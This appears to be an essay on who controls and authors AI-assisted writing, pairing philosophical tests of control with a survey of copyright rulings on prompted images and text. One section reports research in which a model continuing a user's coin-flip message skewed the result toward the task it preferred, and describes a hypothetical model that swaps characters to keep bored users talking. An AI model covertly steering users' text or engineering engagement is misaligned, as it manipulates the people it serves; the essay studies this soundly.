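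On any of these tests, Marta controls her request both times, and she controls more of the second poem than of the first. She gets little credit for the flour on any of them. If her grandmother had been a dentist, the same one-line prompt would have produced the same range of poems, even if one of those poems had happened to mention a bus. Cao makes a similar point with a user who asks for "a cat in boots" and gets one. The picture matches the words, but the user's reasons for wanting it could not have shaped it.

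The tests give different results for the rest. Guidance control depends on whether the process that produced the poem was Marta's own, and she neither built nor trained the model. But Fischer and Ravizza make ownership depend partly on whether people see themselves as the agents of what a process does. If Marta regards using the model as her way of writing, she might count as owning even the one-line process. That process is also weakly responsive, since a different request would have produced a different poem, so on this generous reading she has guidance control. However, her attitude has no effect on the flour, which is a reason to doubt that such ownership gives her control of the text.

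It is also possible to meet either the tracking or the tracing condition without the other. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies these conditions to writing with AI, and treats tracing as whether the person directing the work understood the result and endorses it as their own. Marta could read the flour poem, understand why a model would write it, and decide that it says what she feels. She would then meet the tracing condition with a poem that had tracked almost nothing about her grandmother. She could also write the full page and have the poem printed in a funeral programme without reading it. That poem might track her reasons closely, but she wouldn't meet the tracing condition, because she couldn't have endorsed a poem she hadn't read.

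The original tracking condition also includes the reasons of the people who design a system. The one-line poem fit those reasons well, since it was warm, inoffensive and suitable for almost any grandmother, as a company serving millions of people would want. A poem can therefore be under human control even when the person who asked for it doesn't control it.

The tests disagree most about the aquarium. Marta found out about it by reading, so by Anscombe's standard she didn't write it intentionally. But she intentionally kept it and changed the ending to suit it, and she can explain why. Cao argues that tracking has to allow for such cases, since people often discover what they want to say while they are working. The revised version sets four conditions for control: the person's reasons can form and change during the work, the person weighs those changes instead of just absorbing them, the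 new reasons affect what comes next, and the person can reject the model's usual direction and start one that it didn't offer. Marta seems to meet all four. Poets who find an image while looking for a rhyme haven't foreseen it either, and people still consider them the authors of their poems.

The condition about weighing changes is the hardest to check. Most people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them, so Marta's sincere belief that the aquarium expresses something she always felt is weak evidence that she always felt it. Cao suggests questions that writers can ask themselves, such as which kind of output they would reject even if it were fluent and impressive. These questions help, but the writer answering them is the person whose judgement is in doubt. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* recommends reconstructing the process from the raw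 record of the session, because an account from memory can make the process look more coherent than it was. Marta's record would show that the aquarium came from the model and the new ending from her request, but not whether she would have cared about solitude without the aquarium.

If Marta writes that her grandmother never baked and the poem has her baking, the mistake is in the poem. It is also odd, then, that users commonly respond by rewriting the prompt, as if the shopper in Anscombe's example had bought the wrong things and then corrected the list.

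### Whether steering requires aims

Marta didn't ask for flour, so it is natural to say that the model steered the poem towards it. Whether this implies that the model wants something depends on what "steer" means.

In a loose sense, something can steer without having aims, as a riverbed steers water. Arielli uses "autonomy" in a similarly modest sense, to mean behaviour that arises from a system's own processing instead of from outside commands. By this standard, the model steers whenever its weights make some continuations more likely than others.

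The argument for saying that steering requires aims is that steering normally involves correction. A helmsman turns the boat back after a gust, which a riverbed doesn't do for the water it carries. If a tendency were enough, loaded dice would steer too. Marks and colleagues define agency demandingly, roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaving in ways that bring about the preferred outcome. A habit of putting flour in poems about grandmothers falls far short of that definition.

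Some of what models do looks more like correction. When researchers suppressed the planned word "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the earlier words of the line and ended on another rhyme. That aim was very small and lasted for one line. Assistants that look for information to finish a coding task pursue larger aims, and Marks and colleagues discuss whose aims these are. On one view, the model is like an operating system, and any aims belong to the assistant character it runs. At the other extreme, the model is like an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the character as a mask.

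They also describe a position in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the model learns to switch to a different character whenever someone seems bored. The system as a whole then behaves as though it wants to keep people talking, even if none of the characters does.

The evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is an agent that pursues its own goals in every context.

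A coin-flip experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide whether the assistant would work out a probability with dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model was usually close to even. The model was continuing the user's message, so the assistant character's preferences had apparently affected text outside its own lines. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

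Marta would get flour in her drafts equally often whether the model had an aim or a mere tendency. The difference would show when she tried to remove the flour, because a model with an aim can find another way to achieve it. But if she bans baking and gets soup, then bans soup and gets knitting, either an aim to make her grandmother cosy or a strong tendency to write about cosy grandmothers could explain the three drafts.

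## How copyright law has answered

If a greetings-card company copied Marta's second poem, she would need to own the copyright to stop it, and copyright initially belongs to the author. In a 1989 dispute over a sculpture, the Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who turns an idea into "a fixed, tangible expression". Anyone may use the idea of a poem about a grandmother who drove a night bus, because copyright covers only the expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement. When someone prompts a model, the idea comes from the user but most of the words come from the model. Copyright officials and judges therefore have to decide whether the user controlled the words closely enough to count as their author.

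A work needs very little creativity to qualify for copyright, and effort does not count. A bad limerick qualifies, but a list of facts may not, however long it took to compile. The argument about prompting is therefore about whose expression the output is, and rarely about whether it is good enough or took enough work.

### A machine named as the author

In the simplest case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. The judges pointed out that copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, which makes no sense for a machine. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme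 Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture. National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* explains that the appeals court expressly declined to decide the harder case, in which a person claims to have authored a work using AI as a tool.

### Prompts as instructions

The main American guidance on whether prompting a model makes a user the author of its output is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which followed more than 10,000 public comments. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors.

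Copyright law's answer relies on court cases about people who hire others. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks their software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she wasn't an author, because she had described the program but written none of the code. In another, a man collected maps and gave a printer detailed directions for combining them. He was the author, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already worked out. People can therefore be authors of something that someone else produces, but only if they leave that person almost nothing to decide.

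Image generators determine much of what appears in a picture. The U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added notes on weather, lighting and framing. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled them in. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper.

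### Whether the arguments fit together

When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat, and it took such variation as a further sign that users lack control. Yet it also wrote that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". These statements are compatible if the variation is only evidence of how much control the user had. If one prompt yields cats in different poses, the prompt can't have determined the pose. The Office argued along these lines a year later in a court filing, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It accepted that randomness doesn't prevent registration, but used the randomness to show how much of a picture comes from the generator.

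The argument against treating the user as the author rests on the gap between what the prompt specifies and what the picture contains. Running the same prompt repeatedly makes that gap easy to see, but variation alone does not settle who the author is. Midjourney, a popular image generator, lets users fix the random seed so that the same prompt gives nearly identical pictures, yet the user has specified no more of the picture than before. People's work varies too. A poet who writes two poems from the same notes will use different words in each and is the author of both.

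The Office's treatment of revision is less convincing. It compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more outputs to choose from without giving the user any more control. That describes someone who resends the same prompt. Someone who changes the prompt also changes the odds, which rolling a die again doesn't do. If Marta adds that her grandmother never baked, flour should turn up less often. (How much revision helps in practice is another matter, and in the image-copying experiments it helped only modestly.)

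In its court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office made a narrower claim about an artist who had used 624 prompts. It argued that nothing in the record indicated that the first 623 had influenced how Midjourney processed the last one, and that the artist could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. This argument is better, but it doesn't apply to chatbots, where Marta's request for a new ending does build on the earlier drafts. The Office also said that the case didn't concern newer image models, which can edit a picture in response to plain English.

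### Chance in painting and photography

Some commenters asked why prompting should be different from Jackson Pollock's drip painting or wildlife photography with a fixed camera, since Pollock couldn't control where every drop landed and the photographer can't control when an animal walks past. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure. In both cases, a person did most of the work of turning the idea into a picture.

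Photographers also don't own everything their cameras record. In one case the Copyright Office cites, a man photographed a father carrying his daughter on his back outside a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church.

Prompting differs from photography less sharply than the Office suggests, because a prompt can also specify photographic choices. The cat prompt, for example, asked for a medium shot and soft light. A photographer's choices do fix the result more narrowly, since the camera's position determines the perspective, while countless different pictures would count as a medium shot. But this is a difference of degree, so a sufficiently exact prompt could in principle qualify if the model followed it closely enough. The Office says it might reach a different conclusion if users gain more control over the details.

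### What a user can own

Using AI doesn't disqualify a work. A writer who gets an outline from a chatbot and then writes the book has copyright in the book, and a film with generated special effects is still protected as a film. When a work mixes human and generated material, the Office tries to separate them, as it did in four well-known applications:

| Work | What the applicant did | The Office's decision |
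|---|---|---|
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a picture by hand and had a generator make it look realistic | Registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result |
| *Suryast* | Took a photograph and had a program restyle it after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | Refused |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote a comic and laid out generated images with the text | Registered the text and the arrangement, but not the images |
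| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Generated an image with hundreds of prompts, then retouched it | Refused the whole image, but was willing to consider the retouching |

*Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* both started from the applicant's own picture. The Copyright Office distinguished them by how clearly that picture showed in the output, which is easy to dispute. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) describes the *Suryast* image as having the feel of a Van Gogh but still being grounded in the photograph. Ankit Sahni, who took the photograph, sued in May 2026.

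Editing the output can also count as authorship. Midjourney users can mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part, and ChatGPT users can edit a draft directly or highlight a passage for the model to work on. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control individual elements, but whether they do so in a given work depends on the facts. In 2025 the creator of the image tool Invoke obtained copyright for a generated image because it had sufficient human authorship, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*.

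The law firm Perkins Coie objects that the Office never explains why "assistive" tools give people more control than other tools do. A program that removes a stranger from a photograph has to generate new background in the stranger's place, and the user doesn't choose those details either. The rest of the photograph is still the photographer's, but that concerns how much the program added and doesn't show that the user had any more control over the addition.

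### Choosing one output

Someone can become an author by selecting and arranging material, though choosing only two or three items generally isn't enough. If Anna put twenty generated verses about beekeeping into a booklet, she might have copyright in their selection and order, but anyone could still copy a single verse. Picking the best of eight drafts for her father's card would give her no such claim.

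The argument for giving users copyright in outputs they accept goes back to a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accident as his own and copyright it. Some commenters wanted to extend this idea, known as authorship by adoption, to users who accept an output. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting until the output matches what they want to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the process to a roulette wheel instead. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset doesn't become the author of a painting by finding one that fits.

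The Office agreed with Gervais and the Guild. It reads the engraving case as one about accidents in a person's own work, whereas Midjourney generates the entire picture. The comparison with a painter also fails when someone generates a new image each time, because a painter's earlier dabs stay on the canvas.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won a state art competition. By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four pictures. He chose one, had Midjourney produce variations on it and chose again. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the generated image from his claim. He declined and sued in September 2024.

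Allen argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he had in mind rather than random attempts, according to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had similarly argued to the US Copyright Office that someone who gives a model enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as the output's author.

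The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the tone, style and composition Allen asked for are still ideas, however often he refined them. It also cites instructions in which Midjourney recommended short, simple prompts and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. This is good evidence that the generator followed detailed instructions poorly. But Allen wouldn't disclose his instructions, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody can compare them with his picture. His case is therefore a poor test of the position the three professors were defending.

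*Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides had asked the judge to decide Allen's case without a trial, and that it was still pending on 25 November 2026. The ruling may be narrow. The Copyright Office argues that the judge should defer to its findings unless they were unreasonable, and that even if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider.

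### Rulings in other countries

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result on similar facts, holding that a man who made an image with Stable Diffusion was its author. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, and the court found that the image reflected his personal expression. Allen used about four times as many prompts, so the number of prompts can't explain the different results. The Beijing court counted choosing and adjusting prompts as expression, whereas the US Copyright Office counts them as ideas. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, although several have since protected AI-generated work.

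In September 2026, a district court in Wuhan announced a decision about a 47-episode drama with AI-generated pictures and voices, all of which another company had copied. The court found that the makers had "foreseeability and substantive control" over the final expression and awarded them 20,000 yuan, according to National Law Review's *Wuhan Court Considers AI Token Costs in Calculating Damages for Copyright Infringement*. The makers had written scripts, supplied source images, rejected unsuitable clips and edited the rest. An American court might well protect much of that too, so *Li v. Liu* contrasts more clearly with American law.

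European courts have been stricter about prompts. On 6 November 2026 the Court of Genoa refused to stop the sale of cards and stickers showing "Italian Brainrot" characters, a viral series of surreal mixtures of people, animals and objects. The two creators had documented their prompts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that the court held that this record showed how the images had been generated, not which parts reflected human creative choices. The court was ruling only on a temporary ban, and it didn't rule out protection for generated work in principle. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, a Munich court also refused protection for generated images because they were generic and nobody had reworked them, but it left open the possibility of protection where a person contributes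 more.

Some countries consider factors that the U.S. Copyright Office disregards. Japan's 2024 guidelines include the number of attempts and the choice among several outputs. A 1988 provision in British law assigns the rights in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. Under such a rule, someone could own a text without having controlled any of its wording. A 2022 British government review found no court decisions applying the provision to AI.

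### What the legal test measures

The American test is who determined the details of the expression, not whether users got what they wanted. One exhibit in Allen's case is a set of twelve pictures that Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green glaze). All twelve show a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl, so the prompt gave excellent control to anyone who wanted a picture of such a pitcher. But the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes differed from picture to picture, and the U.S. Copyright Office attributed these details to Midjourney.

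Anna's brother also has excellent control over his spell checker, but he gains no copyright by using it because corrected spelling isn't new expression. Someone who tries to write a dry verse by hand and ends up with a sentimental one still owns the copyright in all of it.

Copyright law has a practical reason to focus on details. A copyright owner can stop other people from copying, so if the person who typed "celadon owl pitcher" owned every picture that the prompt could produce, they would come close to owning the idea of a green owl-shaped pitcher. The Kernochan Center, which studies law and the arts, raised this problem with the U.S. Copyright Office. This problem is a good reason to refuse copyright, but it has no bearing on how strongly the prompt influenced the picture.

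The Office suggests that users' control may shrink if services get better at improving prompts automatically. If a model predicted Marta's taste well, a one-line prompt might give her a poem she liked better than the one she spent an evening revising. Under the American test, she would have less claim to the new poem than to the one she revised.
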